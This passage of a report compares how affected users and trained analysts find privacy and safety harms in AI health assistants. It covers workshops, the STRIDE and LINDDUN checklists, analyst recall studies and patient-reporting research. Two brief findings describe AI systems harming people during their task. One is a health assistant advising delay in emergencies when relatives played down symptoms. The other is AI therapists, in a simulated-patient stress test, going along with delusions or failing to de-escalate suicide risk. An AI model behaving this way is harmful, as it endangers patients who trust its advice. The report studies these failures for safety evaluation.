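Another participant's smart lock was linked to her landlord's app. He could see when she came and went, and could create a temporary password to let himself in. This matches ownership-based access in Slupska and Tanczer's model, except that the person with access is a landlord rather than a partner. A third participant had used an app that promised to match her face to a celebrity's. The male acquaintance behind the app used her facial data to stalk her and find her home. This is the workshops' closest case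 to sensitive inference, and she knew about the threat because it had already happened to her.

When prompted about deepfakes, participants talked less about fake pornography damaging their reputations than about scammers imitating them to deceive their parents, a response the researchers found distinctive. One participant had agreed on secret questions with her parents, such as how old she was when she fell off a wall and ended up in hospital. Others thought about the neighbours and friends whom home cameras record.

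This and the domestic worker's concern for her housemates are evidence against the worry that users will overlook threats to bystanders. But most of these bystanders were people the participants loved or lived with, so the studies provide little evidence about whether users would think of more distant people, such as a former partner whose infection appears in somebody else's medical history.

He and colleagues judged that they had stopped hearing new ideas after the fifth workshop, and the sixth added little. They acknowledged that different participants might have raised other threats. A group that stops raising new ideas has probably run out of answers to those questions, but the list of threats may still be incomplete.

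### What counts as a new threat

When these researchers call a threat new or neglected, they mean that it is missing from published threat models and security research. None of the three workshop studies had a group of experts do the same task, so there is no way to tell how many of the participants' threats a trained analyst would have named.

The review of 40 papers is good evidence of a gap in the published research on threats from abusive partners. The 2021 paper also says that existing threat models do not consider the outing of trans or queer people, but it does not report a similar search to support this. Publications are an imperfect guide to what analysts know, because companies often keep their threat models private and academics may leave out dangers that fall outside their paper's subject.

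The workshops also started from a broader question than the smart-home papers did. Słupska says that her smart-lock model could never have included Home Office surveillance of medical records, because it was limited to a device. A security analyst who was asked what threatens migrant domestic workers might well have mentioned immigration control. Some of the participants' apparent special insight could therefore come from starting with a person's life instead of a product.

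The researchers guessed wrongly what domestic workers feared most, even though they were specialists who had planned the study with a member of the community. This is the nearest thing to a comparison between experts and affected people, and it is some evidence that the two set different priorities. But the guess was informal and concerned how the workers would rank the threats, so it does not show that the researchers would have failed to think of government surveillance.

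The studies also did not test whether each threat was real. One participant in China was frightened to find an X on her door because she had read online that rapists mark their targets' homes. Other participants suspected that influencers invented or exaggerated frightening stories to attract viewers. Workshop organisers can take the woman's fear seriously in its own right, but the mark would count as a unique finding only if there were reason to think it signalled danger.

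### From a conversation to a threat model

Usman and Zappala have proposed a structure for the results of participatory threat modelling. In He and colleagues' summary, a human-centred threat model has four components: context, threats, protective strategies and reflection. Researchers should ask what could harm people, what they do to cope and what gets in their way. Unlike a model of a technical system, this kind of model takes account of emotions, social limits on what people can do, and the need for wider social change.

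Threat modelling should cover protective strategies separately because they can reveal threats that people do not list. One domestic worker's employers banned phones, so she hid hers behind the toilet and messaged her family when she went to shower. Women in China left men's shoes by the door or called themselves "Mr." online. Strategies can also create new risks. Some of the Chinese participants bought security cameras and then worried about what the manufacturers did with the footage.

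Suppose Ruth, the invented user with the family tablet, goes to a workshop at her local library with seven other people who use health assistants. The organisers adapt the 2021 questions to ask what health information the participants most want to protect, what about the assistant makes them uneasy, when they last felt that way, and what they would like to change.

Ruth first types "my hospital records". Then an anonymous answer appears on the screen from someone who most wants to protect the questions they ask at night, and Ruth adds her own, about whether ovarian cancer runs in families. In reply to the second question, she remembers her son picking up the tablet while her mother's letter from the oncologist was still open. Another participant writes that a manager once found out about his epilepsy, and Ruth wonders for the first time what her employer would make of her question. She would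 most like to change the tablet.

A volunteer then helps Ruth sign out of her account on the tablet. While looking through the settings, they find that the assistant has stored that her mother has cancer and may bring it up in later chats, which Ruth did not know. The practical help has revealed a threat that the questions did not, and it is hard to say whether Ruth or the volunteer found it.

In the group discussion, somebody asks whether Ruth's mother knows about the upload. She does not. A woman named Dana says that her husband set up her account and reads her chats, which she had always considered normal until she heard the others talk about their tablets. The organisers ask the participants to check the list before they leave, so that the final wording is theirs. Arranged by Usman and Zappala's components, it might look like this:

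| Context | Threat | Protective strategy | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's family shares a tablet | Her son reads the oncologist's letter | She signs the tablet out of her account | She will probably sign in again when she is busy |
| The assistant remembers facts from earlier chats | It mentions the cancer when somebody else is reading | She deletes the stored fact | A later chat could store it again |
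| Ruth uploaded a letter about her mother | Her mother finds out and feels betrayed | None so far | Only her mother can say how serious this is |
| Ruth asked about inherited cancer | Her employer learns of it and treats her differently | She never uses the assistant at work | A lawyer would have to say whether an employer could get the chats |
| Dana's husband controls her account | He reads what she asks about her health | She asks a friend to look things up | A new account might anger him |

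The answers are invented, so they are not evidence of what real users would say, but they show how different the entries can be. A designer could act on the first two. The third requires a conversation between Ruth and her mother, and the fourth requires legal research of the kind the domestic workers' question prompted. Dana needs help from someone trained to support people in controlling relationships. A volunteer who just changed her password could put her in danger.

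Nobody has mentioned the company that carries Ruth's hospital records to the assistant, or asked what software could infer from her watch data. The organisers could raise both subjects, much as He and colleagues raised deepfakes. The organisers would need to record that they had raised these threats, and note separately anything the participants added.

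## How developers look for harms in health assistants, and the case for trained analysts

A trained analyst would probably have raised the linking company and Ruth's watch data early on, because the usual methods involve drawing every flow of data and asking a fixed set of questions about each one. This lets an analyst list a harm without having suffered it, which matters most for hidden inferences that victims rarely notice.

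### STRIDE

STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist named after six kinds of security threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe its four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. First, the analyst draws a data-flow diagram and writes down assumptions, such as that an attacker could listen in on the connection. Second, the analyst matches each part of the diagram to the kinds of threat that apply to it. A person outside the system, such as Ruth, is open only to spoofing and repudiation, while a running program is open to all six. Third, the analyst works through a *threat tree* for each match, which is a branching list of concrete ways the failure could happen. Finally, the analyst documents the threats that apply.

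| Category | What happens | Possible case in Ruth's household |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A person or program passes as a legitimate user | Her son types on the tablet and the assistant treats him as Ruth |
| Tampering | Somebody changes data or software without permission | Somebody deletes a drug allergy from the assistant's memory |
| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | Everyone uses Ruth's login on the tablet, so nobody can prove who deleted the allergy |
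| Information disclosure | Somebody obtains private information they should not have | An outsider copies records from the linking company |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot reach the system | An attack on the linking company leaves Ruth without her medication list at an appointment |
| Elevation of privilege | Somebody gains access that the system normally restricts | A vendor's support worker gains an administrator's view of health records |

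STRIDE works well when somebody breaks a rule, but many privacy harms happen without anyone breaking one. If the provider infers a pregnancy from data that Ruth agreed to share, nobody has impersonated her or opened a file without permission.

### Running LINDDUN over Ruth's data

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed LINDDUN to fill this gap. It covers seven types of privacy threat, using the same kind of diagram and threat trees as STRIDE. The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* explains these types in plain terms.

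*Linking* means combining pieces of data to learn more about a person or group, so it covers much of what this subject calls sensitive inference. *Identifying* means learning who somebody is when they expected to be anonymous, for instance by matching a badly anonymised dataset to names. In LINDDUN, *non-repudiation* is the threat that a person can't plausibly deny an action, which can confuse people who know STRIDE, where the threat is that a user can deny one. The Open University gives the example of a woman who searches for abortion clinics in a place where abortion is illegal, and whose search history could help convict her.

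*Detecting* means learning something from the mere existence of data. If a login page shows "welcome back" after someone enters an email address, that person learns that its owner has an account. *Data disclosure* includes leaks as well as collecting, using or sharing more personal data than the product needs. *Unawareness* means people have too little information about their privacy or too little control over it. A badly informed user may also harm someone else's privacy. *Non-compliance*, such as unlawful use of personal data, mainly threatens the company, which could be fined.

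An analyst who took the six data flows of Ruth's assistant in turn might write the following.

| Flow | Type of threat | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watch to assistant | Linking | Heart rate, sleep and a question about nausea together suggest a pregnancy |
| Hospital to linking company to assistant | Data disclosure | The linking company passes on her whole record when the assistant needs one test result |
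| Tablet to assistant | Unawareness | Ruth uploads her mother's letter without realising that the assistant will remember facts from it |
| Stored memory to later chats | Data disclosure | The assistant brings up the cancer in an answer about holiday plans |
| Assistant to tablet | Detecting | An alert shows that a cancer genetics clinic has sent a result, though not what the result is |
| Provider to vendors, other apps, authorities | Identifying | A vendor works out whose "anonymous" conversations it holds |
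| Provider to vendors, other apps, authorities | Non-repudiation | A court obtains the chats and Ruth cannot plausibly deny what she asked |
| Provider to vendors, other apps, authorities | Non-compliance | The provider shares health data in breach of a state law |

The list includes a sensitive inference, several third-party disclosures and a harm to a bystander. A careful analyst with a standard checklist could therefore find the main kinds of harm without asking any users. But this exercise overstates what the analyst could find, because the analyst has already heard about the family tablet and the oncologist's letter. An analyst who had seen only the product's design could still write "a person other than the account holder reads the answer", but might consider it too unlikely to pursue.

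Analysts have used LINDDUN on real health-related systems. *Genomic Data Threat Modeling* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, applies it to a laboratory that sequences DNA. NIST uses Shostack's four questions, and in its version "we" means the team doing the threat modelling. The chapter on the second question, *Question 2*, divides the core example into nine flows and finds a linking threat in seven of them. In the first flow, a clerk hands a sample to a technician known for working on a particular disease. Anyone who sees the handover could guess what the donor may have, even though nobody has read the donor's DNA.

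The analysts then checked each threat against PANOPTIC, a catalogue of the steps in real privacy attacks, to confirm that someone could carry it out. All five attack scenarios in the core example passed. One group of these scenarios involves a laboratory insider who infers a donor's state of health, which shows that analysts can find sensitive inferences with ordinary tools. They can also find harm where nobody is attacking. According to NIST's *Appendix C*, the threat is sometimes "the system itself, operating as designed", as it was with the bank that exposed its trans customer.

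### How many threats analysts find

A checklist that contains a threat does not guarantee that the person using it will find the threat. Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE on 57 master's students in computer science, who worked in teams on a system for publishing newspapers online. Two security experts marked the results from the first two years using two measures:

- precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported
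- recall = correct threats reported ÷ (correct threats reported + threats missed)

In those two years the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. In the third year, students analysed a version with login and access controls, and recall fell to 0.31. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 correct threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer on the task did not reliably do better.

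The students were not badly trained by industry standards, though professionals might have done better. They had three lectures of two and a half hours each, partly on STRIDE, while most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of threat modelling training.

The third year also gave some evidence that the checklist helps. Before using STRIDE, the teams were asked to write requirements for logins and access, but all of them neglected logins. After the STRIDE analysis, they added rules about strong passwords, session timeouts and fake versions of the site. The researchers treat this as a preliminary observation because there were only four teams.

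LINDDUN did somewhat better on recall. Wuyts (2015), in *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures*, had student teams apply it to a smart-grid system. The teams reported, on average, about 12 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, with a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.56. No team correctly reported the one detecting threat, which was that an observer could notice when a particular customer's equipment sent an alarm. Wuyts suggests that they overlooked it because this type of threat seldom applies and the alarm revealed little. An alert from a health assistant could reveal much more, as the one from the genetics clinic does. The students were also overconfident, and 73% believed they had found all the important threats.

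Both studies counted a threat as missed only if it was in the method's own catalogue, so the real share of missed threats may have been higher. In a small follow-up, Wuyts checked for gaps in the catalogue. Three privacy researchers who did not know LINDDUN spent about a week analysing the same smart-grid system, while two people who knew the method well, including Wuyts, applied it as thoroughly as they could.

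The LINDDUN analysis found 22 threats, and the three privacy researchers together found 24 valid ones. Only 11 threats were on both lists. Only three were named by all three researchers, and one of these was inference, including inference from anonymised data. LINDDUN had no entry for inference at the time, and Wuyts recommended adding one.

This small study is good evidence that trained analysts can find the risk of sensitive inference, because three specialists named it independently and without a checklist. The study also shows how much specialists differ. The most senior considered harms to society, one junior researcher concentrated on anonymity, and the other concentrated on companies that received data from the system. If users and analysts produced lists that only half overlapped, that difference alone would not show that users had special knowledge, since two groups of specialists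 differed about as much.

In *Knowledge is Power*, Wuyts, Sion and colleagues say that the results of privacy threat modelling depend strongly on the analyst's experience and expertise. They propose recording some of that expertise in reusable catalogues. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues tested a tool that does this. Their test case was a platform for sharing clinical data and training AI models on it. Four experts in cybersecurity, AI security and data science first found 44 threats to the platform, drawing on published reports and research.

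Seven people who said they had no cybersecurity knowledge then analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of them had found every relevant threat. One of the four was a pharmacist who had little or no understanding of AI and struggled to identify the parts of the system. But the tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts, so participants only had to recognise the relevant ones. This suggests that someone like Ruth could find many technical threats with a good catalogue, though the knowledge would have come from the people who wrote it.

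### Who can see the design

Trained analysts also differ in what they can inspect. Shostack distinguishes a system's creators, who have access to its code and decision-makers, from analysts who did not help create it. Outside analysts have to work out the components and data flows by observing the product.

An outsider examining Ruth's assistant could check whether it works without an account and read the privacy notice. One with more technical skill could record the traffic between her tablet and the internet. These checks would not reveal what the linking company does with its copy of her records, or whether errors in the training data make the assistant worse at recognising a rare disease. Developers are therefore best placed to find upstream failures. They also have to secure the whole system, whereas an academic or a bug bounty hunter may be satisfied with finding a single flaw.

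Creators don't always use this access. Shostack recalls that Microsoft's security experts might not hear about a new feature because its developers saw no security implications or wanted to ship it without a review. Microsoft had also simplified its methods so that people could use them after an hour or two of training, and Shostack now thinks it may not have recognised how much quality it was giving up.

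Shostack places threat modellers on two scales, technical knowledge and knowledge of the system. A security engineer at the provider would score high on both, an academic high on the first, and Ruth low on both. Neither scale measures knowledge of where people use the product, on which Ruth would score highest.

### What health developers test

Much of the published testing of health assistants examines their answers. OpenAI released HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations, in May 2025. To build it, 262 physicians who had between them practised in 60 countries wrote more than 48,000 criteria for marking a model's reply to each conversation. A criterion might add points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or take points away for recommending a dangerous dose. Another AI model marks the replies. Some of the conversations came from red teaming by physicians.

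The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the model followed instructions, but none of these headings is about privacy. The dinner ideas that reveal Ruth's pregnancy to her son could score well on all five, because the meals are safe and the advice suits the account holder.

Physicians also did most of the work that OpenAI described when it announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Together, more than 260 of them had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times. The announcement described no similar panel of patients. OpenAI does test privacy in its red-team exercises on connected health data, but the findings of such exercises may depend heavily on the testers' instructions.

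Doctors are the right people to judge much of this, as an independent test of ChatGPT Health showed soon after its launch. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms, producing 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergency cases. For example, it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital at once.

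Few patients could have found this failure by using the product. Someone with ketoacidosis who receives calm advice to wait has no obvious reason to doubt it, and may be too ill to report the error later. The researchers also found that the assistant's advice in borderline cases often became less urgent when family or friends played down the symptoms. Clinicians thought to test for this harm, which arises from the setting of use, so patients are not the only people who can anticipate such harms. The study tested the product in early 2026, and its error rates may not apply to the current version.

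An answer can be correct and still be part of a harmful series of answers. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that harm in therapy usually builds up over many exchanges, as when a therapist keeps reinforcing a patient's negative beliefs. They also doubt that expert red teamers can detect such harm by pretending to be patients, because the conversation does not really affect them.

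Their alternative is to simulate the patients with AI. They created 15 characters with alcohol use disorder, each with mental states, such as hopelessness and confidence, that the software updated as the character talked to an AI therapist. When a crisis arose, the researchers checked whether the therapist assessed the danger, tried to calm the patient, recommended emergency services and asked for human help. Across 369 sessions with six AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, some systems went along with patients' delusions or failed to de-escalate a risk of suicide.

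This kind of testing can cover far more conversations than a panel of doctors could, without endangering real patients. But simulated patients are not really affected, so the results depend on whether the model of the patient's mind is realistic. The list of harms came from published research and interviews with clinical and legal experts. Nine people, including AI engineers, red teamers, mental health professionals and policy experts, then tried the dashboard that displays the results. Patients were represented mainly by simulations. The researchers define risk as psychological or behavioural harm from the therapist, which largely leaves out harm from a partner reading the transcript.

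### What analysts leave out

Every threat model depends on assumptions. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions in 96 threat models of the same system and found that analysts used them mostly to exclude threats from further analysis. This is often sensible, since nobody can investigate everything, but a wrong assumption can hide a threat that the checklist would otherwise have caught. The smart-lock analysts made this mistake when they assumed that owners would share control only with people they trusted immensely.

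In NIST's genomic analysis, the analysts similarly dismissed unawareness as a threat during the handover of the sample, because the donor had given informed consent and knew the options. That may be true in a well-run laboratory, but a donor who signed the form without understanding it would probably disagree. The analysts could have learned of such disagreement only by asking donors.

Analysts may also neglect whole types of threat. The Open University claims that, of LINDDUN's seven threat types, only data disclosure and non-compliance are "top of mind" at most companies, though it gives no figures. Shostack points to attackers, such as bullies and scammers, who use a product exactly as its designers intended. He cites Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who said such attacks caused the vast majority of the harm he saw there.

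*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on what AI developers overlook. The researchers collected about 460,000 *model cards*, the documents that developers publish to describe their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They used an AI model to extract and categorise the risks mentioned in the cards, and checked samples by hand. They then compared these risks with those in 43 research and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents from a database of news reports. The table shows four categories as a share of each source's total.

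| Category | Developers' model cards | Research frameworks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias, toxic content and technical failures. They gave privacy and security less than half the share these topics had among incidents. Researchers gave them a larger share than they had among incidents, with 6% on leaks of sensitive information and 6% on attacks on AI systems, compared with 7% and 1% of incidents. So if privacy is being overlooked, developers seem to overlook it more than trained people in general do.

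Both groups gave malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation, a smaller share than it had among incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms depend on human behaviour that experts find hard to predict. This would fit with users knowing their own adversaries better than analysts do, but the comparison included no users.

The percentages measure how much attention each group gave a subject, not how many risks it found. A developer could list every important privacy risk in one short paragraph and then write ten pages about bias. The incident figures are incomplete because news reports rarely cover cases such as a son reading his mother's test results, and cannot cover an inference that nobody has discovered.

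Model cards are also a poor record of what developers know. Only 14% of the cards had a section about risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the template. Hobbyists may not bother to write down the dangers they know of, and companies often keep their threat models private. The low figure for privacy is therefore better evidence of what developers publish than of what they overlook. Most of the models in the sample were also not health assistants.

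## What the two views predict and how to measure who finds what

Supporters of affected users and supporters of trained analysts can both explain away almost any result unless someone says in advance what would count against each view. Defenders of analysts can blame a missed threat on a hurried analyst or a poor checklist, and workshop organisers can blame the questions when a workshop produces nothing new.

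According to the users' view, living with an assistant gives people knowledge that training can't replace, so users will name valid harms that competent analysts miss. According to the analysts' view, technical knowledge and a good method are enough, so analysts will name nearly everything users name and much more. Few people hold either view this strictly, but the strict versions are easier to test.

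### Predictions for seven kinds of harm

| Kind of harm | Who should find it on the users' view | Who should find it on the analysts' view | Do the views disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Clinicians for medical errors, users for advice that does not fit their lives | Clinicians, because patients have no reason to doubt calm, wrong advice | Slightly |
| Stigma | Users, because they know what other people have held against them | Analysts, because published research describes which conditions attract stigma | Yes |
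| Exposure to a partner or employer | Users, because they know the person and the setting | Analysts, because they ask who could read each answer and can learn about abusers from earlier studies | Yes |
| Inference from combined data | Analysts, because people rarely notice an inference about themselves | Analysts, because privacy checklists include linking | No |
| Data sold or subpoenaed | Users who have reason to fear the authorities, with lawyers explaining how it could happen | Analysts and lawyers, because users often misjudge what the law protects | Partly |
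| Technical attack | Analysts, because users cannot see how the system works | Analysts, for the same reason | No |
| Harm to bystanders | Users, because they know whose information they typed in | Analysts, because they can trace data about people who have no account | Yes |

The predictions in the users' column come from the four mechanisms: knowledge of the setting, knowledge of the adversary, past harm and a reason to care. It would count strongly against the users' view if analysts who had never spoken to a user named nearly all the valid harms that users named under stigma, exposure and bystanders. If users kept adding serious, valid harms under those headings after the analysts had finished, that would count strongly against the analysts' view.

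The prediction about bystanders is the least certain in the users' column, because users have less at stake in those harms. A group of bystanders like Ruth's mother might be better at finding them than users or analysts. The prediction about subpoenas depends on which users take part. The domestic workers in the UK feared government surveillance most, but someone who trusts HIPAA may never think of a subpoena.

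The rows where the two views agree help check the study. For example, if eight patients found more technical attacks than eight security engineers, the researchers should first find out whether the engineers had read the documents.

### A fair comparison

Suppose researchers recruit eight people who use Ruth's assistant and eight outside analysts with experience in security, privacy or medicine. They should also recruit, as a control, eight more analysts with similar backgrounds who work separately from the others. Even two groups of specialists can produce very different lists of threats, as they did in Wuyts's smart-grid study.

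The same thing happens in hospitals. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* cites a report that found almost no overlap between the events staff reported and those reviewers found in patient records. So if users add nine valid harms to the first analysts' list and the second analysts add eight, being a user has made little difference to the number of harms found, though it may have affected the kind.

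Everyone should examine the same version of the product, since a company can change its default settings within months. They should also get the same documents, such as the privacy notice, screenshots of the settings and a simple data-flow diagram. The researchers should not tell the analysts about any user's home, because the study is partly testing what that knowledge adds. The company's own engineers would make a poor comparison group, because any advantage they had might come from access to the code instead of their training.

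The groups also need equal time. If the analysts had a paid week and the users had one free evening, any difference in what they found would mostly reflect the difference in time. *The impact of systematic assessment for adverse events on unscheduled hospital utilization* reports that, among 604 breast cancer patients, doctors' and patients' reports of side effects differed more at sites that had enrolled more patients. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that busy doctors miss more side effects.

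Each person should list harms alone before any discussion, so that the researchers can count how many people found each one. Both groups should get the same questions and examples. The researchers then reword the entries in a similar style and remove phrases that reveal the writer's group, such as "my son". People who do not know which group wrote each entry decide which entries describe the same harm. Taylor, Marcantonio and Pagovich (2008) took a similar precaution in *Do medical inpatients who report poor service quality experience more adverse events*. They interviewed hospital patients about service problems, then looked for medical errors in a blinded review of the records.

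The matching is probably the hardest step. Suppose an analyst writes that somebody other than the account holder could read an answer, and Ruth writes that her son could see the oncologist's letter on the tablet. Ruth has a unique finding only if the coders treat these as two separate harms. The analyst's entry covers her case, but a designer who read it might not think of a teenager using the tablet to look for dinner ideas.

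One reasonable rule is that two entries match only if they agree on who is harmed, who or what causes the harm, and which part of the product is involved. The researchers could also publish the results under a looser rule. If the users' advantage disappeared under the looser rule, the users would have added detail to threats that analysts already knew about. That detail could still help a designer, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a new threat.

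Judges then decide whether each harm could happen with this product and, separately, how bad it would be. These judgments are separate because a user might describe a severe harm that the product cannot cause, and an analyst might describe a real flaw that would bother nobody. Hospital researchers already separate them. In Fowler, Epstein and colleagues' *Adverse events during hospitalization* (2008), a survey of Massachusetts patients, doctors first removed reports that did not describe an adverse event, then rated 57% of the remaining events as significant and 18% as serious or life-threatening. They judged 31% to be probably preventable.

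It is less obvious who should judge harms that depend on how somebody feels. *Clinical trial toxicity reporting by investigators may not reflect patients viewpoint*, from the European Society for Medical Oncology, sets out two positions on side effects. One is that the patient is right by definition, because nobody else can know another person's experience. The other is that clinicians are right, because their training and experience make them more objective. For a health assistant, the judging could be divided between engineers, who can say whether the oncologist's letter could appear on the tablet, and people in the position of Ruth's mother, who are better judges of how much that would hurt.

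Finally, the researchers count the unique findings in each row of the table and list the severe ones separately. They should compare the users' unique findings with those of the second group of analysts, which show how many would turn up without the users.

### How many people it takes

A group can miss a harm because its members are badly placed to see it, or because too few people looked. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, offer a formula that helps to separate the two explanations. They used data from 11 studies in which people had tested or inspected software for features that were hard to use. Applied to threats, it says that if a system has N harms and each person has a chance p of finding any one of them, then k people working separately should find:

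harms found = N × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

One person misses a particular harm with probability 1 − p. All k people miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Multiplying by N gives the expected number of harms found.

The average value of p in the software studies was 0.31. At that rate, five people would find 84% of the harms, because the chance that all five miss a given harm is 0.69^5, or about 0.16. If p were 0.05, five people would find only 23%, and it would take about 36 people to reach 84%.

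The value of p depends on who is looking. Three groups inspected the same telephone banking system, which had 16 known problems. The value was 0.21 for people with no usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for "double specialists", who also specialised in that kind of interface. According to the fitted formula, two double specialists would find about 13 problems, while five non-specialists would find about 8. For a health assistant, a double specialist might be a privacy engineer with a chronic illness, or a patient who has learned threat modelling.

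The curve that best fits the non-specialists' results levels off at 12 problems, although the system had 16. Some problems may have been almost impossible for non-specialists to find, in which case recruiting more of them would have helped little. But Nielsen and Landauer say their model tends to underestimate totals, so the gap is only weak evidence for this.

The formula also uses an average, which can hide differences in how hard the harms are to find. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of finding each of half the harms, and a 2% chance of finding each of the rest. The average is still 31%, but five people would find only 54% of the harms instead of 84%, because they would find nearly all the easy ones and about a tenth of the hard ones. Threats probably vary at least this much. In Wuyts's study, for example, every student team missed the threat from the alarm.

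If p is zero for every outsider, the formula gives zero however many take part. A hundred engineers who had never heard of Dana's husband could not report that he reads her chats, though some of them might describe the general threat of a controlling partner. Likewise, a hundred users like Ruth would not find an upstream failure, such as an error in the training data, if nothing in the assistant's answers revealed it.

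Much of the disagreement between the two views is about whether analysts have no chance of finding what users find or only a small one. Hiring more analysts would help only if they have some chance. A study with eight analysts could not settle this for any single harm, because if each analyst had a 5% chance of finding it, all eight would still miss it 66% of the time. It would take 59 analysts to bring the chance of them all missing it below 5%. Researchers would therefore learn more from the pattern across many harms than from one striking example.

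Nielsen (2000) recommends testing software with only three or four people from each group when there are two different groups of users, because what the groups reveal will overlap. That number could be too small for comparing users with analysts, since the study is meant to measure how much their findings overlap.

### Estimating the harms that nobody found

Counting unique findings does not show how many harms both groups missed. A simple estimate uses the overlap between the two lists. If one group finds n1 harms, the other finds n2, and m harms are on both lists, then:

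estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

The method treats the first group's list as a sample of all the harms. If the second group found half of that sample, it probably found about half of all the harms, so the total should be about twice the length of its own list. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch. When the two lists are equally long, Nielsen and Landauer's equations for two evaluators reduce to the same formula.

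In Wuyts's comparison, the two lists had 22 and 24 threats, with 11 in common. The estimated total is 22 × 24 / 11 = 48 threats. The specialists listed 35 different threats between them, so they would have missed about 13.

This works only if the harms one group finds are no more or less likely than the rest to be found by the other group, and for users and analysts that is unlikely. Suppose an assistant has 32 harms, 16 in the home and 16 in the company's systems. Users find 12 of the home harms and 4 of the system harms, and analysts do the reverse. If the overlap within each kind is what we would expect by chance, the groups share three home harms and three system harms. Each group has found 16 harms and they share 6, so the estimate is 16 × 16 / 6, or about 43, which is 11 too many.

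The estimate is instead too low if both groups notice the same obvious harms. Suppose that 16 of the 32 harms are obvious and 16 are hidden, and that each group finds 12 of the obvious ones and 4 of the hidden ones. They would typically share nine obvious harms and one hidden harm, so the estimate would be 16 × 16 / 10, or about 26. The researchers would believe they had missed only about four harms when they had missed ten.

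In both examples, estimating each kind of harm separately gives the right answer of 16 and 16. This is a good reason to use the rows of the prediction table in the analysis, though a row with few findings would give a very rough estimate. If the two lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

### Hospital interviews and medical records

Hospital safety is the nearest field where researchers have often compared patients with professionals. *Against the silence*, which reports a survey of hospital patients, notes that patients are the only people present at every treatment and consultation. Ruth has a similar advantage at home. But the hospital studies count harms that have already happened, while a threat model must also include harms nobody has experienced yet. The studies may therefore overstate how well affected people find threats.

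*Comparing patient-reported hospital adverse events with medical record review* (Weissman, Schneider and Weingart, 2008) covered 998 people who had been in Massachusetts hospitals in 2003. Doctors used parallel methods to check patient interviews and medical records for adverse events, which are harms caused by care rather than by the illness. The interviews revealed at least one adverse event for 23% of the patients, and the records for 11%.

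The two sources agreed poorly about which patients had been harmed, with a kappa of 0.20 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed somewhat more about serious or life-threatening events, with a kappa of 0.33.

The doctors found 11 serious, preventable events in the records. The interviews added 21 that were not in the records. In nine of these, the symptoms began after the patient had gone home, when the hospital had little chance to record them. The other 12 happened before discharge, which is better evidence that patients notice things hospital staff miss or do not record.

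Patients missed harms too. Going by the two percentages and the kappa, roughly half of the patients with an adverse event in their records described none in the interview. Some had probably forgotten, because the interviews were 6 to 12 months after discharge. The study excluded people who were too ill to be interviewed, and patients who were sedated when something went wrong may never have known.

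*Using Cognitive Probes in a Telephone Survey* (Clarridge, Weissman and colleagues, 2010) describes the wider survey, in which 2,582 patients reported a total of 1,011 possible events. Doctors rejected 98 for lack of evidence and 68 because the illness was the likely cause, leaving 845 (84%). Most of the reports were plausible, but the doctors had only the patients' own accounts and could not confirm what had happened.

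The survey also shows why both groups in a comparison need the same questions. Interviewers first asked directly about complications from medicines, surgery and tests, which produced 540 accepted events. They then asked the same patients about 11 symptoms and conditions, such as infection and nerve damage, and the patients described another 300. Events from surgery rose from 141 to 292, even though interviewers had already asked about surgery.

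### Suspected drug side effects

The UK's Yellow Card Scheme has collected reports of suspected side effects from health professionals since 1964 and directly from patients since October 2005. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, analysed the next two years of reports, 5,180 from patients and 20,949 from professionals.

Patients reported 16,566 different pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction, such as a particular statin and muscle pain, and professionals reported 28,775. Only 4,340 pairs, or 10.6% of all the different pairs, came from both groups. Patients alone reported 12,226 pairs, and professionals alone reported 24,435.

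These are suspicions, and the groups were often reporting on different people who took different drugs, so it would be wrong to count them all as unique findings. Childhood vaccines, for example, were among the drugs professionals reported most often, while patients reported more on drugs for the heart and circulation.

The kinds of harm differed as well. About 31% of patients' reports mentioned a psychiatric problem, compared with 12% of professionals' reports. In a sample of reports, 47% of those from patients described the effect on their lives, compared with 12% of those from professionals. Professionals reported relatively more heart problems, and more reactions that put people in hospital or killed them. Patients unsurprisingly reported fewer deaths, since a severe harm can leave the person best placed to describe it unable to do so.

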